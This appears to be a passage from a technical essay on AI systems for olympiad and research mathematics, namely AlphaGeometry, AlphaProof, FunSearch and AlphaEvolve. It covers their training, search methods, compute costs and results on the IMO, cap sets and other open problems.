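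AlphaGeometry's training may still have been useful. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, human-designed rules solved only 18 problems, even with 250 processors working in parallel for an hour and a half. Random points contain no knowledge of geometry, so the jump from 18 to 25 with random points more likely reflects a better engine or more attempts than better suggestions. On that reading, the language model's 11 extra problems show how much learning helped one particular engine in 2024, and it would help a stronger engine less.

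*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the same month, presents InternGeometry, a language model agent that solved 44 of the 50 problems. It trained on 13,000 data points, 0.004% of the number used to train AlphaGeometry 2. This fits the appendix on pretraining, where earlier knowledge helped most at the start. The comparison with AlphaGeometry 2 isn't controlled, because the systems differ in many other ways and one data point in reinforcement learning may be used for many attempts.

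InternGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved, plus the two that AlphaGeometry 2 had tried and failed to solve. The six it left unsolved are therefore the ones that AlphaGeometry 2's language could not express, which involve inequalities or a variable number of points. By the start of 2026, specialised systems could solve nearly every olympiad geometry problem that their languages could express.

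### Is geometry a special case?

Geometry is clearly a special case in one respect. Wu's method can in principle decide any geometric statement whose hypotheses and conclusion are equations, and Trinh and colleagues accept that algebraic methods could settle all 30 of their test problems, given enough time and memory. Siddharth Bhat, who co-wrote the paper on Wu's method, compared IMO geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room". No such procedure exists for mathematics as a whole, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers.

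Geometry theorems are also unusually easy to generate. A random diagram nearly always contains true facts, a short list of rules finds many of them, and with a fixed set of points the engine eventually has nothing new to deduce. This is why AlphaGeometry could generate its own training data. The Pythagorean triples problem was tractable for a related reason, since the required colouring turned out to be impossible from 7,825 onward. If the first failure had come at a number a thousand times larger, the same solver would probably have produced only longer and longer colourings.

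Trinh and colleagues argue that their approach could extend to other branches of mathematics, because many of them need some equivalent of the auxiliary point. They say each new subject would require a formal implementation of its objects, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine, and a procedure for tracing conclusions back to the premises they used. They concede that each of these is hard to build, and that the formal groundwork for combinatorics was still at an early stage. AlphaGeometry 2 does not cover even inequalities between lengths, and Chervonyi and colleagues describe adding them as a substantial undertaking.

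AlphaGeometry's narrow language has benefits as well as drawbacks. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to prove theorems in Lean but left plane geometry to AlphaGeometry 2, because gaps in Lean's geometry library made many olympiad problems impractical to state. Lean can express number theory, algebra and much else that AlphaGeometry's language cannot. But it has no short list of rules that covers those subjects completely, so an agent proving theorems in them has to get its ideas from somewhere else.

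## AlphaProof and its training on formal proofs

AlphaProof uses a neural network that learned to prove theorems in Lean, mostly by attempting them. Google DeepMind tried it on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and published the full method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, November 2025). The design follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaProof needed a very large supply of theorems to practise on because each theorem is a new starting position, whereas every chess game starts from the same one.

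### Proof as a one-player game

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, short commands that each carry out a piece of reasoning. Lean displays a proof state, which lists the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. A valid tactic changes the state, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

The AlphaProof team illustrates a tactic with the theorem that, for any whole number $n$, some prime is at least as large as $n$. One possible tactic is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which gives the name $p$ to the smallest factor above 1 of $n!+1$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. We then need to show that $p$ is prime and that $p\ge n$. It is prime because the smallest factor above 1 of any number is prime. If $p$ were smaller than $n$, it would divide both $n!$ and $n!+1$, and therefore also 1, which is impossible. These steps are routine once somebody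 has thought of $n!+1$, but the proof state contains no hint of that number.

AlphaProof treats proving as reinforcement learning. Its state is the text that Lean displays, its action is a tactic written as text, and every tactic earns a reward of $-1$, so short proofs score best. The return $G$ is the total reward from a state until the end of the proof:

$$G(s)=\begin{cases}-1+G(s') & \text{if a tactic leads from } s \text{ to } s'\\[2pt] \min_i G(s_i) & \text{if } s \text{ consists of separate subgoals } s_1,s_2,\dots\end{cases}$$

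For example, suppose two tactics split a theorem into two subgoals, one of which takes two more tactics to prove and the other five. The return is $-7$, although the proof contains nine tactics. The team counted only the longest branch to reward the agent for dividing a theorem into parts of similar difficulty.

The agent can also try to disprove a goal by proving its negation. When it finishes, the standard Lean program checks the whole file, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on three axioms that Lean users commonly accept.

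In this set-up, Lean serves as a partial, human-written world model. It computes the exact result of each tactic, so AlphaProof doesn't have to learn to predict it. The goal is also easy to replace, since the same network and search can take any theorem that Lean can express. But Lean computes only one step at a time, so the network has to learn to predict which tactic begins a path to a finished proof.

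### The network and the search

The proof network has 3 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as AlphaGeometry's language model. One part processes the proof state and another generates six candidate tactics at a time. A separate output, the value, estimates the return, which is in effect how many more tactics the proof needs.

The search builds a tree with the theorem at its root and a branch for each tactic it tries. In each simulation it starts at the root and follows a path down to a state it hasn't explored, where the network proposes tactics and estimates a value. It then uses that estimate to update every state along the path. To choose a path, it takes the tactic $a$ at each state $s$ that maximises

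$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1},\qquad Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

Here $V(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the return, so $-V$ is the estimated number of tactics left. $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the tactic, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives it, and $c(s)$ is a weight that grows slowly as the search returns to the state. The first term favours tactics that seem close to a proof, and the second favours those the search has tried less often.

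The network affects AlphaProof's search mainly through which tactics it lists and how well it estimates the number of tactics left. The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* gives $\gamma$ as 0.99, so $Q$ is 1 when one tactic is left, 0.91 when ten are left and 0.61 when fifty are. The temperature $\tau$ is 200, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.997 and a probability of 0.001 into 0.966. Once a tactic is on the list, the network's confidence in it therefore hardly counts.

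The list of tactics is also short. By my reading of the settings, the search would draw a second batch of six only after visiting a state about 2,150 times, and a third after about 6,800 visits.

 At states it visits less often, it has to make do with the first six, minus any that Lean rejects.

When a theorem splits into subgoals, the search works first on the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, because the attempt fails if any subgoal does. AlphaProof keeps the whole search tree until it finds a proof or a disproof or uses up its budget, so it never has to commit to a move as a chess player does.

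### What the network learned before it practised

The team first pretrained the network with roughly 50 passes over about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical text, from which they had removed all Lean code. This was meant to give the network a general grasp of logical structure, programming syntax and mathematical language.

The network then learned Lean from Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems written by volunteers. The team extracted about 300,000 pairs from its proofs, each made up of a proof state and the tactic a person used there. The tactics came to about 5 million tokens, and the network had already read about 60,000 times as much code and mathematics. In this stage, it also began learning to estimate how many steps a proof has left. The stage took about 10 TPU-days, equivalent to one of Google's neural-network chips running for 10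 days.

The AlphaProof team also added about 100 elementary theorems, some definitions and some reusable tactics to the library by hand. Mathlib itself contains powerful tactics, such as `linarith`, which proves an inequality by adding up others.

### Turning a million problems into 80 million

Training by trial and error requires problems to attempt, and people had written far fewer of them in Lean than in English. The team therefore built an autoformalization system, which automatically translates ordinary mathematical language into a formal one.

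Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand, from school algebra to olympiad level, and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. With those 50 as examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model, generated reasoning for the other translations. The team fine-tuned a copy of Gemini on the roughly 7,000 training examples this produced. The copy then generated new translations of problems that already had a correct one. AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the correct one, and whenever it succeeded, the team added the example to the training data, which eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

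The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU-days over the course of the project, more than the reinforcement learning.

Many of the translations were wrong. When the translator made one attempt at each of 50 olympiad problems, experts accepted 60% of the results. A wrong translation can still be useful for practice, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any statement that Lean accepts. For instance, the translator might write "$n-1$ is less than $n$" for Lean's natural numbers. Subtraction there stops at zero, so $0-1$ is 0, and AlphaProof can disprove the statement by taking $n=0$.

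A mistake in the target theorem is much more serious, since the agent may prove a different theorem from the one intended. Experts make these mistakes too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements drawn mainly from research mathematics, has needed corrections to 291 unfaithful statements, even though people review every contribution. People therefore supply significant structure when they write a correct formal statement.

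### Learning from its own proofs

In the main reinforcement learning stage, a program called the matchmaker assigned AlphaProof problems, choosing at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The matchmaker gave the highest priority to problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. Problems AlphaProof had repeatedly failed to solve got a tenth of that priority, and those it consistently solved got a thousandth. The limit for each problem started at 250 simulations and rose after failures to at most 16,000.

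AlphaProof learned only from successful attempts. When it found a proof or a disproof, training made the tactics in it more likely and corrected the estimates of how many steps remained. Human proofs from Mathlib made up 10% of the training material throughout, and the agent's own proofs and disproofs made up the rest.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. By the end, the network could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. This is an example of amortisation, in which computation during training reduces the search needed to solve problems later.

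Translation and reinforcement learning together took 180,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips for 45 days. That figure leaves out pretraining.

### Training on a single theorem

If a long search fails to prove a theorem, AlphaProof can train further for that one target. The team calls this test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target, guided by 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant. It might simplify the theorem, generalise it, propose a lemma or look for an analogy. For a theorem about the 17-point graph, a natural variant would be the same question for five points and groups of three. Other variants come from a program that systematically alters the theorem's assumptions and conclusion. Promising variants serve as seeds for more, and after up to 15 rounds each target has hundreds of thousands of variants.

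AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the target theorem and its variants, starting from the network from the main training stage. This adapts the network's parameters to that theorem.

This bears on the idea that one world model serves every goal. Two copies of AlphaProof with different target theorems would start with the same knowledge but learn different things, much like the two superhuman agents, one of which learns metallurgy and the other prime numbers.

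### Scores on past olympiad problems

The team tested AlphaProof on formal-imo, a set of 258 past non-geometry olympiad problems that experts had translated into Lean. The table gives the percentage AlphaProof solved. Each budget is the average computation per problem.

| Budget per problem | All (258) | Algebra (107) | Number theory (74) | Combinatorics (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
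| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof solved 27.9% of 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates with its smallest compute budget and 56.1% with its largest. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier system in the comparison, solved 5.3%.

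Test-time training brought large gains, but it also used far more computation than search alone. The 500-day runs used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour searches and solved 14.6 percentage points more of the olympiad problems. Before that, a 360-fold increase in search alone had added 10.5 points. At the same rate of gain per doubling, another 1,000-fold increase in search would have added about 12 points. Search may well level off before then, and the team presents test-time training as a way past the limits of search. Still, these scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from learning about the target problem and how much from extra computation.

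Test-time reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems use 80,000 TPU-days, as much as the whole main reinforcement learning stage. The 258 olympiad problems used about 129,000. It solved around 38 more of them than the 12-hour search did, which works out to roughly 3,400 TPU-days for each additional problem.

### Why combinatorics lags

Combinatorics accounts for 30% of the problems in formal-imo and well over half of those that AlphaProof failed to solve at the largest compute budget. Increasing the budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, raised the combinatorics score by only 9 points, compared with 37 for number theory.

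One likely cause is the training material. The translator succeeded on 81.3% of the algebra problems in its olympiad test, 76.9% of the number theory problems and 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. These percentages match 13 of 16, 10 of 13 and 7 of 21 problems, so the samples are small, but the gap is wide. AlphaProof presumably practised on far fewer faithfully translated combinatorics problems than one would expect from the total of 80 million.

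Two problems from the 2024 olympiad show why combinatorics problems are harder to translate into Lean. The first problem asks for every real number $\alpha$ such that $\lfloor\alpha\rfloor+\lfloor2\alpha\rfloor+\dots+\lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$ is a multiple of $n$ for every positive whole number $n$, where $\lfloor x\rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down. Lean already has definitions for all of these concepts, so the problem can be stated in a line or two. In the fifth problem, a snail named Turbo must cross a board with hidden monsters and goes back to the start whenever he meets one. The problem asks how many attempts he needs to be sure of getting across. A translator has to define the board, the legal placements of monsters, the paths, and a strategy that depends on what Turbo has discovered. Experts failed to produce a correct Lean version within the first day.

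Definitions like these also make the proof harder, because Mathlib has no theorems about Turbo's board. Algebra benefits more from the library. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 olympiad consists mainly of applying a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages and then calling `nlinarith` with a few hints. This tactic searches for a way to combine inequalities. No comparable tactic completes an argument about strategies on a board.

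Some combinatorics problems may need rarer ideas, such as an unusual construction that routine steps won't reach. The scores don't show whether AlphaProof does poorly on combinatorics for this reason or because good training problems are scarce. Retraining it on a large set of combinatorics problems translated into Lean by experts would help distinguish the two. If its score stayed low, the difficulty would lie in the mathematics or in Lean's library.

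### The 2024 olympiad

The team stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. The olympiad's judges had said they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also produced correct versions of problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

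Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof needs a definite statement to work on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs and had a set of worked examples, supplied 500 candidate answers for each problem, always including the correct one. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. The answer to the first problem, for example, is the even whole numbers. A guess of all whole numbers would be wrong because $\alpha=1$ and $n=2$ give $1+2=3$, which is not divisible by $n$. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for the first problem, 98% for the second and only 7% for the sixth.

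The sixth problem is about functions $f$ from fractions to fractions such that, for every $x$ and $y$, at least one of these equations holds:

$$f(x+f(y))=f(x)+y\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(f(x)+y)=x+f(y)$$

The problem asks for the smallest number $c$ such that $f(r)+f(-r)$ never takes more than $c$ different values. The answer is 2. The function $f(x)=2\lfloor x\rfloor-x$ gives two values, since the sum is 0 when $r$ is a whole number and $-2$ otherwise. AlphaProof has to find a function like this to refute the guess $c=1$. Refuting $c=3$ requires a proof that three values are impossible, which is most of the problem. Ten minutes of search is very unlikely to be enough for either.

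AlphaProof solved the first, second and sixth problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, each after two to three days of test-time training. It failed on the third and fifth, which were both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the fourth. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the proofs under the olympiad's rules and gave all four full marks, a total of 28 points out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), that was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants solved the sixth problem.

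The contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours. Wieser (2024) announced the result in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, on a forum for Lean users. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked there whether a system that took three days over one problem could claim a silver medal. He added that the students would also have solved far more with three days, but congratulated the team on going well beyond earlier systems.

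Later systems have surpassed these results. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported a gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

### How general was the knowledge?

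AlphaProof relied on two bodies of learned knowledge. The first was in the proof network, which was pretrained on code and mathematics. In one passage the team describes the source as a broad web corpus, so it may have included some other text, but the network was not a general-purpose model like Gemini. Any knowledge it carried over from pretraining to Lean came from closely related fields.

Pretraining was probably important for AlphaProof. The system writes tactics as text, and a network with random parameters would almost never write a valid one, so it would find no proofs to learn from. AlphaGeometry 2 gained no lasting benefit from pretraining in mathematics, but it had hundreds of millions of correct geometry proofs to learn from, whereas AlphaProof had 300,000 state-tactic pairs before reinforcement learning began. The AlphaProof team calls pretraining "an essential foundation" for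 learning from such a small collection, but they report no run without it, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

Pretraining also makes the scores on past problems harder to interpret. The team kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data and removed similar problems from the translator's source material, but the pretraining text may have included discussions or solutions of old olympiad problems in ordinary language. This doesn't affect the 2024 olympiad result, because training ended before the problems became public.

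The second source of knowledge is Gemini, which trained on a wide range of text. Gemini translated the practice problems, wrote the variants and guessed the olympiad answers, so AlphaProof's results depend partly on a general model. Translating the problem about Turbo, for instance, requires knowing what it means to go back to the start. Gemini needed further training on thousands of examples to translate the problems, but it guessed the answers with only instructions, examples and Python.

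The general model interpreted the questions, and a separate network found the proofs after training for 80,000 TPU-days on formal problems. This division of labour is weak evidence for a single shared world model.

### The limits that the team describes

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* says that domain-specific training on this scale is probably beyond most academic research groups, even though pretrained models are now freely available. The team also wants a more efficient alternative to spending several days on each hard problem.

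The team's other main reservation is that competition problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts and recurring themes, while research also involves theory building, in which mathematicians add new concepts. The team regards extending test-time training to theory building as an open question, along with giving an AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful. In 2024 David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, told Semafor that AlphaProof was not yet adding to human mathematical knowledge (*Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest*).

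AlphaProof can introduce a useful object inside a proof, as the tactic with $n!+1$ does, but the object isn't then added to Mathlib as a definition. It can influence later proofs only through the network's parameters, if the network trains on that proof.

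## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for programs

A system can find new mathematical objects without any training on the branch of mathematics they belong to. FunSearch, built at Google DeepMind, used an existing language model for writing code without changing its parameters. The model proposed short programs, an evaluator scored their outputs, and the better programs went back into the prompt as examples to improve on. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of this loop on several open problems. The best-known result concerns cap sets.

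### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Three such entries add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal or all different. The same rule defines a set in the card game Set. The game's 81 cards correspond to the vectors of length four, and a cap set is a layout that contains no set.

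In two dimensions the nine vectors form a 3-by-3 grid, and the largest cap set contains four of them, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). These four have only 0s and 1s as entries, so three of them could add up to zero only if they matched in both positions, which would make them the same vector.

Any five points in the grid include three that add up to zero. Three different points add up to zero exactly when they form a line, if we let lines leave the grid on one side and return on the other. Every column is a line, so five points with no line among them would have at most two in each column and would have to split into 2, 2 and 1. Three other lines pass through the point that is alone in its column, and the remaining four points all lie on those three lines, so two of them must share a line with it.

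The $2^n$ vectors containing only 0s and 1s form a cap set in $n$ dimensions, but larger cap sets exist. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors to choose from, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around $3^{1600}$.

### How the search works

A person starts FunSearch by writing an evaluator and, usually, a skeleton, which is a program with one part left for the model to fill in. The evaluator for cap sets returns the size of the set, or nothing if three of its vectors form a line. The skeleton is a greedy algorithm that scores every vector with a function named `priority`, the only part the model writes. It then sorts the vectors by score and goes down the list, adding each vector that doesn't complete a line with two it has already added.

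The first version of `priority` returns 0 for every vector, so the greedy algorithm follows the order of the list. In two dimensions, with the vectors in dictionary order, it takes (0,0) and (0,1), rejects (0,2), takes (1,0) and (1,1), and rejects everything else. This gives a cap set of the largest possible size. In eight dimensions the same procedure gives the 256 vectors containing only 0s and 1s, so the skeleton reaches half the size of the eventual record without any contribution from the model. It also guarantees that every program that runs produces a legal cap set. The best sets remain reachable, because a function that ranks the members of such a set first will always produce it.

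FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations called islands. In each cycle, it picks one island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. The prompt shows the weaker program as `priority_v0` and the stronger as `priority_v1`, followed by the opening line of `priority_v2`, which the model completes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this best-shot prompting. FunSearch runs the new program, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and otherwise stores it with its score. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a top program on a surviving island.

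FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on a large body of code, and drew about a million samples from it for a typical result. The team did not fine-tune Codey further on cap sets or any other target problem, so everything FunSearch learned about a problem was in its collection of programs. It started a new collection for each problem.

This is quite close to the planner with a replaceable goal. The team gave the same system a new evaluator and skeleton and applied it to online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin at once. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. In one test with 5,000 items, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.98%, and FunSearch's rule exceeded it by 0.68%. The same model, with the same parameters, produced both packing rules useful in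 warehouses and sets of vectors with no obvious use. But for each problem, a person had to write a skeleton as well as an evaluator.

### The 512-point set and the capacity

FunSearch matched the best known cap set sizes in three to seven dimensions. In eight dimensions it found a cap set with 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496. The older constructions combined smaller cap sets in complicated ways, and FunSearch was not given those methods. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

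The winning program was a few dozen lines of odd-looking arithmetic that repeatedly checked whether an entry near the start of a vector equalled its counterpart near the end. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this pattern to write out the set by hand as four groups of 128 vectors. The first group contains the vectors with no zeros in which at least two of three particular pairs of entries match. Half of the $2^8=256$ vectors without zeros meet this condition.

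Mathematicians also want to know how fast the maximum size $c_n$ grows with the dimension $n$, which they measure by the capacity

$$C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n}$$

Each cap set gives a lower bound on $C$. Four points in two dimensions give $4^{1/2}=2$, and 112 points in six dimensions give about 2.195. The new set gives only $512^{1/8}\approx2.181$, so it didn't improve the bound. The best bounds came from admissible sets, which are used to combine small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has exactly $w$ non-zero entries out of $n$, no two have them in the same positions, and any three must satisfy a further condition. A full-size admissible set, written $I(n,w)$, has one vector for every choice of positions, so $I(12,7)$ has 792 vectors and $I(15,10)$ has 3,003.

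In 2022, a search using SAT solvers had raised the lower bound to 2.2180. FunSearch found an $I(12,7)$, which raised it to 2.2184. The team read the program and noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with symmetries of this kind, which produced an $I(15,10)$ and a bound of 2.2194, followed by a partial set of 237,984 vectors in 24 dimensions and a bound of 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound was still much higher, at 2.756.

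For the 17-point graph, supplying the symmetry by hand removed nearly all the work. Here the symmetry first appeared in the system's own output, but people had to recognise it and build it into the next search.

### Which parts mattered, and what they cost

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of FunSearch with one component removed at a time. Each version had five runs to find the full symmetric $I(15,10)$.

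| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the starting prompt, over and over) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With five runs each, the difference between two successes and none could easily be luck. The average sizes are more informative, and they fell most when the team removed the skeleton or the evolution. StarCoder, an openly available code model with 15 billion parameters, did slightly worse than Codey but still found sets large enough to improve on the previous capacity bound.

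To make random changes, the team wrote a procedure that inserted, deleted and altered operations in the code. They tuned it while looking at FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had to add by hand. After more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 vectors short of the full set. Random changes still worked better than the team had expected, reaching roughly nine-tenths of the target. The team took this as a sign that the skeleton and the selection contributed a lot.

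The team also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver. For each target, they ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each, fixing ten variables differently in every copy. Without added constraints, the solver found $I(9,5)$ but nothing larger, while FunSearch reached $I(12,7)$. The solver reached $I(11,7)$ with constraints an earlier researcher had worked out by hand, and FunSearch reached $I(15,10)$ with the symmetry it had revealed. Unlike FunSearch, a SAT solver can sometimes prove that no solution exists.

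The supplement estimates that reproducing an admissible-set experiment, with two million programs, would take 15 GPUs and five ordinary servers two days and cost $800 to $1,400. That is 30 GPU-days, excluding pretraining of the code model, compared with 80,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's main training. A discovery can also take many runs. If each of the 140 cap set runs cost about as much, the total was $112,000 to $196,000, or at least $28,000 for each run that reached 512.

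### What the code model contributed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that FunSearch's language model uses little context about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". FunSearch then selects the best of these programs.

A good source of programs still shortens the search greatly. Universal search over raw Python text would spend about $2^{-5600}$ of its time on a 700-character program, whereas FunSearch, in the runs above, generated roughly six million programs for every full $I(15,10)$ it found. The skeleton and the evolution account for some of that improvement, since no run succeeded without them. But the runs that used random changes instead of the language model had both and failed after many more attempts, so the model's tendency to write sensible programs must account for a good part.

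It is harder to say whether the model also used knowledge of mathematics. The best evidence that it did is that all three runs that found a full $I(12,7)$ without being told to look for symmetric sets found a symmetric one, although fewer than 1% of such sets are symmetric. A mathematician might also try symmetric sets first. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. A rule that treats many positions alike takes less code than one that handles each separately, and both FunSearch's selection and human programmers favour short code, so the model could have produced symmetric sets from programming habits alone.

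These results give no evidence that the search drew on knowledge of the physical world. StarCoder, which was trained almost entirely on public code repositories, did nearly as well as Codey, which came from a general language model. But code repositories are full of physics simulations, accounting software and comments in English, so StarCoder had not learned about programs alone. A model trained only on artificial code with no subject matter would be a cleaner test, but the supplement reports no such experiment.

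### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented a more powerful successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any language. An evaluation can take hours on many machines, compared with at most 20 minutes on one processor for FunSearch. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for better suggestions. Its prompts can include an explanation of the problem, equations and papers. It needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. It also improves as the underlying model improves, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models.

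FunSearch's programs constructed an object directly, whereas most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical programs search for one within a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, starting from the best object found so far. A single call to the language model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of trials, each needing little computation. Early programs tend to make large improvements from a random start, and later ones make fine adjustments.

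AlphaEvolve's most publicised result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and treating a 4-by-4 matrix as four 2-by-2 blocks gives $7\times7=49$. For 56 years, nobody had found a method for complex matrices that used fewer than 49 and also worked recursively on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all.

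People supplied the starting program for this, a standard optimiser that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. AlphaEvolve made it a much better optimiser over 15 changes. It added random noise to the updates, let a limit on the size of the numbers rise and fall in cycles, and penalised entries far from whole or half numbers. Apart from the last, these are common tricks for training neural networks, and they would be just as useful for fitting a weather model. This is better evidence for shared knowledge than anything in FunSearch, because a model that had learned to tune optimisers from people with quite different goals used that skill to find an algebraic identity. The same system also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres and part of a chip design.

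The white paper also covers more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. One improvement was to the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping balls that can touch another ball of the same size. This number is six in two dimensions. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593, and the best known upper bound is 868.

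Some of these records were soon beaten. One problem asks how closely a function combined with itself by convolution can resemble a flat block, on a scale where 1 is perfect. AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. After seeing that result, AlphaEvolve's users ran it for longer, and it also found gradient-based methods and reached 0.961. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source rival matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published figures on five of nine problems.

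### Sixty-seven problems and the value of a hint

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of AlphaEvolve in mathematics. The team included Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner. Wagner had earlier trained a new network for each conjecture. The team tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

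The model's proposals clearly drew on known mathematics. On several classical inequalities whose best cases are in the literature, it proposed the right function almost immediately. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, AlphaEvolve found that function, the bell curve, within two iterations. An ordinary optimiser would have produced a list of numbers that resembled a bell curve. In another test, the team hid the problem, which was about how common prime numbers are, and said only that the score was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function as relevant. (This function is 1 for a product of an even number of different primes, −1 for a product of an odd number, and 0 for any other number above 1.) AlphaEvolve's final score was 0.938, below the 0.9926 given by Sylvester's nineteenth-century bound.

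AlphaEvolve did much worse on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which the model didn't seem to connect with anything in its training data. The best constant is $(11+\sqrt{61})/12\approx1.5675$, but the search reached only 1.508. When the team asked for a general pattern, AlphaEvolve quickly found one that gives 1.5, which mathematicians once believed was the best constant, and then stopped improving. With hints from a paper that disproved this, it reached about 1.533. So part of AlphaEvolve's success on these benchmarks came from recalling known results.

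It also found things that were not simply there to recall. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. In three-dimensional space over the whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, where $p$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve constructed one with

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points, or 1,481 of the 4,913 available when $p=17$. This slightly refines the earlier bound. The construction relies on squares modulo $p$, as the solution to the 17-point problem does, and the team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper with the earlier constructions. Gemini Deep Think then derived a proof of the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves, which was too much for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

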